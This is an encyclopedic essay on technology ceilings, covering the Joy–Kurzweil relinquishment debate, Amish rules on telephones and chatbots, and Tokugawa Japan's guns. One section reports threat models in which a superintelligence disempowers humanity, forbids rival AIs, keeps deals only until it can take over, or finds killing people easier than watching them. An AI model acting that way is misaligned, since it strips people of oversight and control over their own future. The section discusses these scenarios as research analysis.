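# Technology ceilings and human autonomy: chosen restraint, imposed limits and who may change them

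## What is a technology ceiling?

A technology ceiling is a lasting limit on which technologies a people may build, own or use, or on how powerful those technologies may be. Some peoples set their own limits, as Amish church districts do when they decide which machines their members may own. Others accepted a limit from a stronger state in exchange for protection or aid, or had one imposed on them after losing a war. The idea now also appears in debates about artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers want humanity to stop short of building machines more capable than itself, and others expect that such machines, if anyone builds them, will prevent humans from building more of them.

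A technology ceiling can prohibit a kind of technology or limit its amount. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, let Britain, the United States and Japan keep battleships but capped each country's total battleship tonnage.

Ordinary safety regulation differs from a ceiling because it governs how people use a thing that they are free to have. A speed limit regulates cars, whereas a rule that nobody in the village may own a car is a ceiling. Some AI reformers want to license high-risk systems or create an international inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and both ideas presuppose that the systems will exist. The Statement on Superintelligence of late 2025 instead called for a ban on developing AI far beyond human ability, to stay in place until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it.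 *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) puts the number of signatories at about 68,000. The distinction between regulation and a ceiling is not sharp, since a licence that no applicant ever obtains amounts to a ban.

A society is not under a technology ceiling merely because it lacks know-how. Medieval Europe had no antibiotics because nobody knew how to make them, not because anyone had forbidden them. A rough test is whether the technology would soon appear if the rule were lifted. This gets harder to judge as a ceiling ages, because craftsmen die without passing on their skills, and a society that once forbade a technology may no longer know how to make it.

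### Chosen, bargained and imposed ceilings

A technology ceiling can be chosen, bargained or imposed. The people under a chosen ceiling adopted it and can lift it by their own procedure. The people under a bargained ceiling accepted it in exchange for something. An outsider sets an imposed ceiling, and the people under it cannot lift it.

Real cases mix these kinds of ceiling, and a single case can change from one kind to another. President Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States in 1969 without waiting for any other country, and a later president could have reversed the decision. In 1975 the country joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which made the same limit part of a mutual promise with other states. Germany's case is harder to classify, because its delegates formally agreed to have no tanks, submarines or military aircraft when they signed the Treaty of Versailles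 in 1919, but they signed under threat of invasion.

A ceiling that a majority chooses can also feel imposed to the minority who voted against it, and to children born under it later. People who accept a ceiling in a bargain for protection can also lose the ability to leave, as the protector grows stronger and leaving becomes harder. It is therefore more useful to ask whether people could have refused a ceiling, and whether they can get out of it now, than to label it chosen or imposed.

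### Who sets, interprets, enforces and revises

Any technology ceiling involves four roles: setting the limit, interpreting it, enforcing it and revising it. In the village without cars, the elders set the rule. If a farmer buys an electric cart, someone has to decide whether it counts as a car and, if it does, someone has to make the farmer sell it. If the nearest hospital moves forty miles away, someone must be able to reconsider the rule.

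In a small village, the same elders may write, interpret, enforce and revise a rule, and a farmer who disagrees can argue with them in person. Between unequal powers, it matters a good deal which of these roles the weaker side holds. It loses fairly little by letting an outsider enforce the rule if it keeps the right to interpret and revise it. But if it gives away the right to interpret a rule it wrote itself, it may find a generation later that a ban on cars also covers bicycles. Drafters sometimes leave a role empty, too. The Statement on Superintelligence sets two conditions for lifting the ban but names nobody to judge whether either has been met.

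When one party is much stronger than the others, it often enforces the ceiling, protects the people under it, or both. That party is the guarantor, and the community, state or civilization under the limit is the capped people.

The burden a ceiling places on the people under it depends partly on its breadth. A ban on one device allows related work to continue, but a ban on a whole field also prevents any accidental discoveries that field would have produced. Duration matters as well. A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless someone renews it, so those who want to keep the limit have to argue for it. It also matters whether the guarantor keeps the forbidden technology. The five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers kept their bombs, while the other members promised never to build any. A guarantor that keeps the technology benefits from the limit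 even if it is badly set, whereas one that gives it up has the same interest as everyone else in getting the limit right.

### Joy, Kurzweil and relinquishment

Bill Joy's article "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in April 2000, greatly influenced the modern debate about a ceiling for all of humanity. Joy, the co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, developed it from a short talk he gave the previous October, printed as Joy (2000) in *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads*. He said in the talk that nuclear, chemical and biological weapons had often needed large-scale work such as uranium processing, or expertise and facilities that few people had. He expected the powerful technologies of the new century, genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms), to be small, portable and usable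 by small groups.

The *Wired* essay focused on self-replication. A bomb goes off once, but an engineered germ or a tiny machine that copies itself keeps spreading after its maker has lost control of it. Joy proposed "relinquishment", in which humanity would hold back the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge" (quoted in Markoff, 2000). Joy cited the American renunciation of biological weapons as a precedent, and wanted scientists to adopt strict codes of ethics so that others could trust the promise to hold back.

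This was an unusually deep ceiling because it would have deliberately kept some things unknown. It also left the four roles largely unspecified. Joy largely conceded this to Casey Walker in *An Interview with Bill Joy*, saying that society lacked the institutions to make such a choice and would have to develop new ones.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who had helped to alarm Joy, replied that October in *Promise + Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He accepted that the dangers were real but thought the proposed remedy was too broad. He argued that nanotechnology results from a general trend toward smaller parts and that people in countless separate projects are advancing it for their own reasons, so no one could halt the whole field. Trying to, he thought, would deprive the sick of future treatments and drive the work underground, where only terrorists and other irresponsible people would have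 the expertise.

Kurzweil's alternative was "fine-grained" relinquishment. In one example, the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, had proposed a guideline under which engineers would forgo building physical things that can copy themselves in a natural environment. Another example was the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle's design for a machine that could copy itself only by fetching the instructions from a secure central server. Merkle's design builds the ceiling into the hardware, and whoever runs the server holds most of the four roles at once. Kurzweil returned to fine-grained relinquishment in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, and still described the right "granularity" as the hardest issue to settle.

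Much of the disagreement with Joy is about whether defence can keep up with attack. In a magazine article excerpted in the Foresight Institute's *Fine-grained relinquishment of nanotechnology*, Kurzweil argued that defensive technology would grow along with the dangers, and that broad bans would only distract people from building it. His evidence was the computer virus, which he estimated did damage worth less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit of computers and networks. Joy's answer, in the interview with Walker, was that a defender against engineered germs has to stop every one, including the unknown ones. The computer virus is a weak test of that, because people can repair a computer after an attack. Kurzweil granted that computer viruses rarely kill, but thought this supported his case, because a deadly threat would provoke a far more serious response. That may be true, but in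 a plague the response could come after the first wave of deaths.

A narrow limit takes less away from the people under it, but enforcing it requires closer inspection. Anyone can see whether a laboratory exists, so a ban on laboratories is easy to check, but a ban on only those nanomachines that can copy themselves requires inspectors to get inside the laboratory and understand the work.

The philosopher Max More argued against relinquishing technologies in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), published by the Extropy Institute, which promoted transhumanism, the project of enhancing human beings through technology. More argued that six billion people would never all agree to relinquish, and that forcing them would turn a "utopian fantasy" into a "frightening dystopia". Even Kurzweil's version would restrain only careful people and leave reckless ones ahead. More also objected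 on moral grounds that disease and ageing kill people every day, and that a ceiling on the relevant research would let those deaths continue. More cited the spread of nuclear weapons as proof that bans can be evaded, but only nine states have them after eighty years, which suggests that limits can also slow the spread of a technology.

If neither goodwill nor governments can maintain such a limit, one option is to have a machine enforce it. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) doubted that even fine-grained relinquishment could work without an AI guardian somewhat smarter than humans to enforce it.

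### Living beside a stronger AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at human level or above. The word "general" sets it apart from a program that only plays chess or only reads X-rays.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human, or than all humans together, at nearly every intellectual task. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023) imagines systems that run hundreds of times faster than people, combine into larger ones and could replace whole companies or nations.

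Goertzel imagined people building a guardian deliberately. Other writers think humans may end up with one whether or not they ask for it, and that its terms would be roughly that people may govern themselves as they like but may not build a rival to it. Few of these writers spell this out as an offer, so it has to be pieced together from several arguments.

The reasoning begins with doubt that humans will stop by themselves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty for stopping, and acknowledges that it would give up useful AI, burden industry and end the United States' lead. In *Against Coercion*, the philosopher Maria Sekatskaya (2026) considers a permanent and universal freeze the safest course but unenforceable, because each state fears that its adversaries will get there first. She notes that in March 2023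 many leading researchers signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for at least six months, and no pause followed. This is some evidence that humans won't stop by themselves, but not much, because the letter was only a request and a treaty with inspectors would be a different test.

Suppose somebody builds a superintelligence that shares human aims only slightly. Vladimir Nesov argues in the essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* that such an AI would have no use for humans but could let them live well on a tiny share of its resources. To do so, it would need only to care about them a little and be safe from any danger they might pose.

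Humans might threaten even a much stronger AI by trying to build a competing superintelligence, as Nate Soares points out in *But why would the AI kill us?* Together, the two essays suggest the terms of the supposed offer. The AI loses nothing by letting people run their own courts and farms, but a second superintelligence could take everything from it. In the physicist Max Tegmark's similar "Gatekeeper" scenario, as summarized by Conn (2017) in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, an AI interferes only as much as it must to prevent another superintelligence.

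Soares draws the opposite conclusion from the same danger, arguing that killing clever people is easier than watching them when they are trying to escape. He thinks an AI would never make the offer unless it cared about humans at least a little, and that making it care even a little is almost as hard as the whole problem of aligning AI with human values. Nesov is more hopeful. An AI that learned from human writing might pick up the mild goodwill that most people would feel toward a civilization of octopuses, if saving it were safe and took almost no sacrifice. One reader of the essay replied that humans have a poor record with indigenous peoples and endangered species, so an AI may not learn such goodwill from their writing.

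Self-interest could also lead an AI to the same arrangement. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a misaligned, greedy AI that takes what it can from human output. The less people produce, the less there is to take, so a patient AI holds back. The economist Mancur Olson gave a similar explanation for why a settled tyrant robs less than a passing bandit. Nesov would reject the premise, since a mature superintelligence would not need anything that humans make.

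The model also reveals a problem with the offer. Humans do better in the model when they can switch between AIs, because competition limits what any single AI can take. Sekatskaya likewise relies on several AIs to police each other. Humans lose that protection if the guarantor forbids every rival and no other AIs already exist.

The guarantor might also break its word. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues point out that deals between humans tend to work when neither side can be sure of winning a fight. They expect an AI that seeks to preserve itself to honour a deal only until it can take over, which a superintelligence could do from the first day. Humans might call the result a bargain, but they could not have refused it and could not leave it. Theories of autonomy disagree on whether people in that position govern themselves.

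A technology ceiling raises two questions for any people living under it, whether a state or a machine guarantees the limit. The first is whether a civilization can go on learning and changing in the ways it cares about when one line of technology is closed to it. The second is who can change the limit if it turns out to be too broad or out of date, and what the people under it can do if the only party with that power gains from keeping it.

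## How do the Amish decide which technologies to accept?

Amish church districts set, interpret, enforce and revise their own limits on technology, which makes them one of the clearest living examples of a chosen ceiling. The Amish are a Christian group that grew out of the Anabaptist movement of sixteenth-century Europe, whose members baptized adults rather than infants. They are named after Jakob Ammann, who pressed for stricter practice in the 1690s. In *You hold the whole world in your hand* (2015), the historian Steven Nolt counted more than 300,000 Amish in 31 American states and eastern Canada. The number has since passed 400,000.

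The Amish have no headquarters or national rulebook. Authority lies with the church district, a congregation of roughly sixteen to twenty households that usually has a bishop, two ministers and a deacon. Each district has its own Ordnung, a mostly unwritten set of rules on dress, leisure, media and machines, which members promise at baptism to obey. The Old Order Amish, the main traditional branch, usually forbid members to connect to the public electricity supply or to own a car, television, radio or personal computer, according to Elizabethtown College, which has a research centre on the Amish.

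### What the rules protect

The Amish use some machines, although outsiders often assume they dislike them. Nolt begins with an Amish man who holds a patent and runs a shop full of modern machine tools but wants nothing to do with a mobile phone. According to Nolt, Amish churches worry most about devices that make a person independent of everyone else. Wetmore (2007), in *Amish Technology*, describes a stricter standard, that a technology should strengthen Amish tradition and religion as well as fit in with them. These standards reflect an ideal the Amish call Gelassenheit, which Diane Zimmerman Umble (2003), in *Sinful Network or Divine Service*, explains as yielding to the will of God and, in practice, to the church, one's elders and one's parents.

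This explains why the Amish may ride in cars that they may not own. A man who hires a neighbour to drive him has to ask, pay and fit in with the neighbour's schedule, whereas an owner can leave when he likes. It also explains why the rules differ between school, home and work. A typical Amish school has a clock, a heating stove and a hand pump for water, because school is where children learn what matters. Homes have a little more technology, and a builder working on a distant site for outsiders may use power tools that his church would not let him keep in a workshop at home.

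A family whose house is connected to the electricity grid can plug in whatever it buys next without any discussion. By using batteries, bottled gas and naphtha lamps instead, the Amish can approve devices one at a time. The usual answer to a new device is therefore "not yet", and those who want it have to make the case.

### From trial to rule

A decision usually starts with someone trying the technology. In an orderly account by Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, which Newport retells in *Approach Technology Like the Amish*, an early adopter asks the bishops for permission, they usually grant it, and the community then watches closely how the device affects the things it values. Tenner's *Plain Technology* (2005) also reports that bishops allow experiments before they rule. Kelly's own summary, quoted in Humanitas' *The Amish are pro-technology*, is that the Amish judge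 new things by experience instead of theory, and ban more than they adopt.

Fieldwork suggests that Amish people often adopt a technology without getting permission first. In *Critical Making*, the media scholar Lindsay Ems reports on interviews with 34 Amish business and church leaders between 2011 and 2014. One of them, a minister named Noah, had once put a gasoline engine on his corn picker when the church expected farmers to use only horses and their own hands. He got into trouble, and the next year everyone around him had an engine on theirs. When Noah asked his father why he had never tried it, his father said he had, once, while everybody else was still husking by hand.

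During a trial, people compare notes with neighbouring districts and argue about what is practical. Leaders join in, and Ems argues in *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over* that they often have more influence in these personal conversations than in formal rulings. In an article that Peaceful Societies summarizes, Wetmore quotes a minister who said the Amish try to find out how an invention "will affect us as a people, as a community, as a church". Speed and profit count for less, though few Amish business owners ignore them.

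Members make the formal decision twice a year, when they go through the Ordnung together and affirm it before the spring and autumn communion services. A district should be at peace before it takes communion, so the timing gives everyone a reason to settle quarrels. Nolt writes that a bishop cannot decide for the church and that every baptized man and woman has an equal vote. According to the Ordnung article on Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, two objections are enough to keep a rule unchanged. Elizabethtown College describes a larger role for the leaders, who it says update the rules, usually with input from members.

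These accounts may describe different districts, but an equal vote also doesn't guarantee equal influence. The bishop manages the agenda, so he can delay ratifying something he dislikes, or ignore a forbidden device as it spreads until nobody remembers objecting to it. Because the meeting mostly reaffirms old customs, members have more room to experiment with a new device than with one the district has long disapproved of. A district may confirm its ban on telephones in the house without saying how far away the shared telephone must be, and members then test the distance until someone complains.

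The Amish accept many technologies with conditions. Bishops have generally allowed inverters, which turn battery power into ordinary household current, so that shops can run cash registers and typewriters. Some Amish worry about inverters because the same current would run a television. Compressed air, which drives the tools in many Amish workshops, doesn't pose this risk. In Wetmore's article, one minister joked that no Amish person had yet got a television to run on it.

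A rule can outlast its original reasons. Lancaster County's Amish forbade tractors in the fields when tractors were large, expensive and clumsy on small plots. By the 1940s compact models had overcome many of these drawbacks, but the ban stayed. Wetmore's work suggests one reason is that horses and buggies also mark the Amish off from their neighbours. A practice that sets a group apart is hard to give up even when the practical arguments for it have gone.

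Disagreement can split a church, because members who think a device is sinful won't accept it on a majority vote. *Amish Workarounds* (Ems, 2014) describes Cong's study of a northern Indiana settlement where, in the 1980s, most members wanted kerosene refrigerators but some leaders did not. Many churches adopted the refrigerators, one conservative bishop lost his position, and a small group moved to southern Michigan to live without them.

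In Lancaster County the leaders won a similar fight. They had forbidden certain modern machinery, but many districts were already using it, and in 1964 the bishops barred four districts from communion for failing to enforce the ban. By April 1966, according to Knowledge (XXG)'s *New Order Amish*, sixty-five families had joined a breakaway group. A district is formally free to write its own Ordnung, but neighbouring districts can refuse to share communion with it, a serious penalty for people whose relatives live in the next district. Some splits have little to do with machines. *Realignment and Division in the Amish Community of Allen County, Indiana* traces a 2005 split that was mainly about evangelical theology.

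### The telephone in Lancaster County

Umble found that promoters started fourteen telephone companies in Lancaster County between 1898 and 1912 and courted farmers in particular. Their advertisements promised access to market prices, help in emergencies and time saved. One also read "a telephone in the home gives you a social distinction in the country", but to the Amish, social distinction was closer to a reason to refuse a telephone. Some farmers also strung their own wire from fence post to fence post, linking four to six neighbours on a party line, on which any household could hear the others' calls.

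Some Amish families installed telephones anyway, which led to a dispute around 1910. *Shunning The Telephone*, in Invention & Technology, reproduces one of the few written accounts, by an Old Order man. Two women were gossiping on the telephone about another woman, who was listening on the same line. The quarrel reached the church, and the bishops and ministers concluded that if people were going to use telephones that way, they had better not have them. Some members gave theirs up, but others refused, and the church lost about a fifth of its members in the resulting split.

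The telephone was probably only part of the cause. The man who wrote the account supposed there were other issues, and the Beachy Amish, whom *Invention & Technology* identifies with the breakaway group, put the split down mainly to their unwillingness to practise shunning. The magazine may also be simplifying the history, since the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Amish Timeline* traces the Peachey church to the 1910 schism and dates the Beachy Amish to 1927.

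The Old Order Mennonites, a related horse-and-buggy group in the same county, made a different choice about the telephone. Their bishop, Jonas Martin, preached against telephones and in 1905 forbade members to own shares in telephone companies. In 1907 an elderly and very conservative deacon begged him to avoid a split, and Martin gave way. Lay members could have telephones if they paid for them, but clergy could not. Both communities could change their own limits, but each lost something by its choice. The Mennonites weakened their limit to stay together, while the Amish kept theirs and lost a fifth of their people.

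The Amish did not give up telephoning. Families clubbed together to put a telephone in a small shed at the end of a farm lane, where several households could use it for emergencies and, later, for business. LancasterHistory, the county's historical society, notes that these "community phones" may stand at the lane's end or in a barn, but never in the home. A caller has to walk to one, can't linger in comfort and never has a call interrupt dinner. The ban on home telephones has remained in Lancaster's Ordnung ever since, according to Amish America's *Do Amish use telephones?*

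The same compromise appeared much later in southern Maryland. The Seattle Times' *Technology calls* (2006) describes at least twelve private phone booths that Old Order Mennonite and Amish families in St. Mary's County had built over the previous several years, including one inside an old oil tank and another in a former chicken coop. The community had rules about how far a booth must be from a house and how loudly its phone could ring.

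### Mobile phones and the black-box phone

Mobile phones came to the Amish through the building trade. Nolt reports that in the early 1990s, Amish carpenters used them while building houses in new developments that had no telephone lines yet. The phones seemed like an extension of the business telephones that most churches already allowed, and one man called them "okay 2.0".

Then phones gained texting, cameras and, especially after 2007, fast internet access. Many Amish already considered the internet off limits, and now people carried it with them. An Amish businessman who had given up his own phone explained the problem to a group of young people in Lancaster in 2014. He believed that individuals don't consistently make good choices alone and need the church's advice, but a private screen hides their choices from anyone who might advise them.

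Hidden devices are also hard to police. The blog Computational Complexity (2007) pointed out that bishops could enforce rules about wires and cars because anyone could see them, whereas a person can use a mobile phone without anybody's permission. Peaceful Societies (2007) reported that Lancaster's bishops strongly disapproved of mobile phones but did not know who had them. Ems repeatedly met people who owned a mobile phone even though their church forbade it. According to an excerpt from Ems's book in Amish America's *Amish On Using High Tech*, the etiquette is that those who use such devices should do so respectfully and out of sight.

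One Amish settlement adopted the black-box phone as a compromise over mobile phones. About a hundred construction crews left the settlement every day and needed to call customers and suppliers, but several ministers wanted members to give up the mobile phones they already had. The ministers feared that private texts would help people conduct affairs and that smartphones would bring pornography. The black-box phone is an ordinary desk telephone with an attachment, the black box, that connects it to the mobile network. It is deliberately bulky and takes power from a vehicle's cigarette lighter. A crew shares one, everybody nearby can hear the conversation, and it can't send texts or reach the internet. Amish America's *The Amish “Black Box” Phone* reports that growing numbers of Amish around the country use one every day.

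Nolt found a similar bargain in districts in Illinois, Indiana and Pennsylvania. Members got rid of their mobile phones, and the church accepted a box that connects an old-fashioned cordless handset to the wireless network. The church also made a concession, because this kind of phone is easier to bring into the house than one kept in a shed at the end of the lane. It was a clever way to make the rule enforceable, since the approved device was too big to hide and the church did not need to search anyone's pockets.

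Some workarounds look more like ways to keep using a machine while formally obeying the rule against it. Noah's construction company once lost $200,000 by underpricing its goods, and his partner Dan, who was not a minister, began buying computers. Dan's father, a bishop who worked for the company, told them they could not go on like this. So they gave the computers to an outside supplier of Mennonite background on a handshake, but left them on the same desks, where the staff kept using them every day.

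Ems sees this arrangement as a deliberate way to keep technology precarious, since the supplier could in principle take all the computers. Noah thought that unlikely, because the supplier wanted the company to do well. He admitted feeling guilty about the computers, and agreed with Ems that the guilt might make him use them more sparingly. It may, but the bishop's objection changed who owned the computers and left their use much as it was, which suggests that a ceiling on ownership is easier to satisfy on paper than a ceiling on use.

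### Chatbots on a flip phone

Reports from 2026 show the same process beginning with artificial intelligence. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* summarizes Erik German's story in *New York* magazine about Old Order Amish in Holmes County, Ohio. One man, Lewis Wengerd, wanted to research an excavating machine but had no computer at hand. His church bans smartphones, so he used a flip phone to call ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which answers questions aloud over the phone. Harrison Dupré's *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT* also covers the Holmes County story and quotes a user whose opinion of the chatbot improved with use.

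These are anecdotes from one settlement, and they don't establish how many Amish use AI. They do show a weakness in rules about hardware. A ban on smartphones keeps out the internet, video and texting because those used to need a screen. Members can talk to a chatbot over an ordinary telephone line without breaking the ban, and could do so from a telephone in a shed at the end of a lane. A district that objects to chatbots would have to make a rule about whom, or what, a member may call, and neighbours can't check that by looking. If the telephone is any guide, members will settle the question after years of use, and some districts will settle it differently from others.

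### Joining, leaving and shunning

People join an Amish church by baptism rather than by birth, usually between about eighteen and their early twenties, after a period called rumspringa ("running around") in which some of them try cars, computers and parties. Tenner, citing Donald Kraybill, the leading sociologist of the Amish, says that more than 90 percent of young people accept baptism. More recent estimates are generally about 85 to 90 percent, and the strictest groups tend to keep the largest share. In The Technium's *Why Technology Can't Fulfill*, Kelly reports that an Amish friend knew of only two or three people who had left, out of about 300 his age in his church.

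Kelly's conclusion that young Amish people know exactly what they are giving up is too generous. Rumspringa lets them try cars and music, but it does not give them the schooling that most outside careers require, since Amish education stops after the eighth grade, an arrangement the Supreme Court protected in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Their parents, friends and future spouse are usually all on the side of staying. Experience of the outside world also varies widely. CBS News' *How Lovina Zook left the Amish and found an online audience* (2026) profiles a 23-year-old who grew up in a conservative community without using a mobile phone or a computer, and who now has six million followers online. Her case shows that leaving is possible, but not that it usually goes so well.

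Leaving has much more serious consequences after baptism. People who never join the church have broken no promise and can usually stay on good terms with their families, but a member who buys a car has broken a vow. If private warnings and a public confession don't settle the matter, the church excommunicates the offender, and members shun that person, for example by refusing to share a table. The church will take back a member who repents. Ems, who admires much of Amish life, says that shunning can be devastating. Most members choose to accept the technology ceiling once, at about twenty, and that choice binds them for life.

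Members who stay may also find it hard to be heard. Smith (2026), in *As multiple sex abuse cases hit Amish country, women urge leaders*, reports that Katie Troyer, an Amish woman, told more than a hundred others at a meeting in Ohio that many victims of sexual abuse and domestic violence suffer in silence, and that church leaders often make things worse for those who speak up. Prosecutors have charged one bishop with failing to report suspected abuse. The leaders whom these women are challenging over abuse also manage the meetings at which districts settle their rules on machines. Those rules may affect victims more directly too, since a shared telephone on which everybody can hear the conversation discourages affairs but also makes it harder to call for help privately.

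### Dependence on the surrounding country

The Amish limit the technology they use, but they still depend on the society around them. According to Kelly, they buy metal for their mowers, kerosene, solar panels, cotton cloth and doctors' services from it. They use modern hospitals, and fellow church members often pay the bill. Many farmers use herbicides and genetically modified seed. The black-box phone needs a mobile network and a vehicle to plug into, and the crew that carries it needs a non-Amish driver. The Amish also refuse military service, so other people defend the country they live in.

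Kelly argues that the Amish way of life is a choice, "but a choice enabled by the technium", his word for the interlocking system of human technology. If the Amish had to mine their own ore and weave their own cloth, he thinks, their life would no longer be Amish. That seems right, although outsiders also depend on the Amish to some extent, since they buy Amish furniture, food and carpentry. The success of the Amish shows that a community can live well under a technology ceiling while its neighbours have none, but it doesn't show that all of humanity could, because no one would then be left outside the ceiling to supply things like antibiotics.

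The Amish also depend on the law. Many regard insurance as a failure to trust God and each other, and in the 1950s and early 1960s some refused to pay Social Security tax, which funds the American public pension. In 1961 federal tax agents seized three horses from Valentine Byler, a Pennsylvania farmer, to collect what he owed. In 1965 Congress let self-employed members of a religious group opt out if the group had existed since the end of 1950 and looked after its own dependants, and if the members gave up the benefits. The exemption did not cover employers, and in 1982 the Supreme Court ruled that an Amish employer had to pay the tax for his Amish workers. Congress extended the exemption to such cases in 1988.

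In the terms of the first section, the Amish keep all four roles in their own ceiling, while the United States is a guarantor that protects them but doesn't set the limit. The Amish have little say over that protection and could not keep their way of life for long without it. Small administrative changes can also cause conflict. CBN News' *Amish Man Reportedly Jailed Over Electronic Permit* (2026) covers a dispute in Minnesota in which critics accused a county of making it a crime to be Amish. As governments move their paperwork online, Amish who avoid computers will need new exemptions to keep living as they do.

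Kelly also objects to what the Amish give up. He writes that they have found deep contentment, but in jobs as farmers, tradesmen and housewives, with no place for a mathematical genius or a full-time composer. He calls this selfish, because everyone's chances depend on other people having invented new tools and occupations, and he thinks people have a duty to add to them. He describes the loss fairly, but his charge of selfishness would condemn anyone who prefers a quiet life, and he himself notes that the Amish are exceptional volunteers.

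### Amistics

In Neal Stephenson's novel *Seveneves* (2015), people living about five thousand years in the future use the word "Amistics" for a culture's choices about "which technologies they would, and would not, make part of their lives". In Stephenson's telling, every culture makes such choices and most do so without noticing, but the Amish are unusual because they choose knowingly.

Brian Boyd applies the term "Amistics" to AI in The New Atlantis' *Why We Need Amistics for AI*. He complains that people let a technology arrive and then write an "ethics of" it, when they should first decide how they want to live. Ethan Zuckerman, in an essay that the Berkman Klein Center's *The Amish approach to AI* (2024) introduces, asks whether people can have "an Amish-inspired conversation" about what they want these systems to do. The evidence from Indiana suggests that the Amish are less deliberate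 than this. Noah's corn picker became normal in a year because his neighbours copied it, and bishops sometimes let a device spread because a ruling would cause trouble. Even so, an Amish district holds a meeting every six months where someone can raise the matter, and most towns have no similar meeting.

Boyd's main concern is who counts as "we". AI companies say they act for all humanity, and he doubts that anyone can. He gives the example of the Meaning Alignment Institute, which used money from OpenAI to survey about 500 people, through a chatbot, on which values should guide ChatGPT's answers to hard moral questions. Participants then voted on which value was wiser in a given situation, and 89 percent agreed that the resulting map of values treated their own fairly. Boyd, following the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, replies that power lies with whoever chooses the options. This is a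 good objection to a company's survey, and it also applies to an Amish bishop who controls the agenda, though his members can confront him after church.

A more serious problem with the analogy is that refusing AI protects a community less than refusing cars does. An Amish district that refuses the car escapes most of what it dislikes about cars, whatever its neighbours drive. Boyd himself says that AI will be interested in people who are not interested in it. He objects to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's call to "shut it down" because nobody has the legal power to do so, and because asking the question for the whole world keeps a community from asking what it wants. But if Yudkowsky is right that a superintelligence would kill everyone, a community that had decided against AI would die too. A school board can sensibly practise Amistics when it decides whether pupils may use chatbots,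 but it can't stop a laboratory from building the next model.

Ems also warns against applying the Amish model wholesale to modern life. It works among a few dozen households who share a faith, see each other constantly and have somewhere else to go if they lose an argument. The refrigerator dissenters could move to Michigan, but whichever side lost a worldwide vote on AI would have nowhere to move to.

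## Did Tokugawa Japan really give up the gun?

An Amish district can refuse a machine because a few dozen households agree to do without it. Writers who want to show that a whole country can do the same often cite Japan under the Tokugawa, the family of shoguns (military rulers) who governed from 1603 to 1868. Under them, some 250 lords ran their own domains with the help of the samurai, a hereditary warrior class. *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), by Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College, argues that Japan mastered firearms and then abandoned them for more than two centuries. Historians of Japan have mostly rejected this argument.

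### Perrin's account

In the usual story, Portuguese travellers brought the matchlock, a long gun with a smouldering cord that lights the powder, to the island of Tanegashima in 1543. Japan's lords were at war with one another, and within two years smiths in several places were making copies. *A Giant Step Back* (Watt, 1979), a review of Perrin's book, repeats its figures: one side brought 10,000 gunners to a battle in 1575, and twenty years later the Japanese could land 40,000 in Korea. Perrin thought that by then Japan probably had more and better guns than any European country, and more skill at using them.

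In Perrin's account, the samurai then turned against the gun. They had spent their lives mastering the sword, the spear and the bow, and a peasant with a little training could now shoot them dead. The new government took control of gun-making and allowed very little of it. Guns slowly fell out of use, although Kirkus Reviews (1979) pointed out that nobody officially banned them. Perrin also suggested other motives, according to an essay in the Nippon Foundation's library: the Japanese wanted to restore a code of ethics that guns had damaged, foreigners already thought the country impossible to invade, and many Japanese despised a Western culture that they associated with guns, Christianity and trade.

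Many readers connected Perrin's book with nuclear weapons. Perrin himself offered Japan as a model for controlling them, and in the afterword he attacked the theory that people will inevitably use whatever they learn to make. Rain's *Giving Up the Bomb* reviewed the book together with one on the dangers of nuclear war. Students on a course published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2003) had to explain how Japan turned back "the tide of progress on the gun" and what others could learn from it.

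Watt enjoyed the book but doubted its lesson, since the events took place during a long peace, in a feudal society closed to most foreigners. In making this objection he accepted Perrin's facts, but Japanese historians have disputed them since the 1980s, as Enomoto explains in *Giving Up the Gun?* (2018). English-language writers on gun control mostly went on citing Perrin. Even opponents of gun control used the story. David Kopel, an American gun-rights advocate, argued that Japan had managed to disarm its people only because it was a dictatorship, so Americans should not want to copy it.

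### The guns that stayed in the villages

Tokugawa Japan had many guns, and peasants owned a large share of them. In 1641 the villagers in some of the main parts of the Kumamoto domain had 2,173 guns. On Shiiba mountain, in the south, 955 households had 436 hunting guns in 1745 and 586 by 1836. Enomoto, who collects these figures from Japanese archival studies, also reports that villagers in the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000 guns in 1687, while the domain's samurai had 200.

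Peasants wanted guns because deer, boar and monkeys ate their crops. *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) breaks down what appears to be the same Matsumoto survey. Of 1,040 guns, villagers used 439 to scare animals off the fields, 87 for hunting and 14 for self-defence. Officials confiscated the other 500. *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (Howell, 2009) argues that for most of the period people thought of such guns as farm implements. Guns clearly became weapons again only from the 1840s, when villagers grew afraid of bandits and masterless samurai.

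The usual estimate, which Shigeo Sugawa based on the size of the samurai class, is that 150,000 to 200,000 guns were in circulation, most of them left over from the wars. Howell warns that the real number may have been far higher, and Galindo García's figures for one large domain, Kishū, support that warning. Its villagers had 6,994 guns for hunting and scaring animals, and officials confiscated another 8,013. If those counts don't overlap, Kishū's villages alone had about 15,000 guns, a tenth of Sugawa's lower figure for the whole country.

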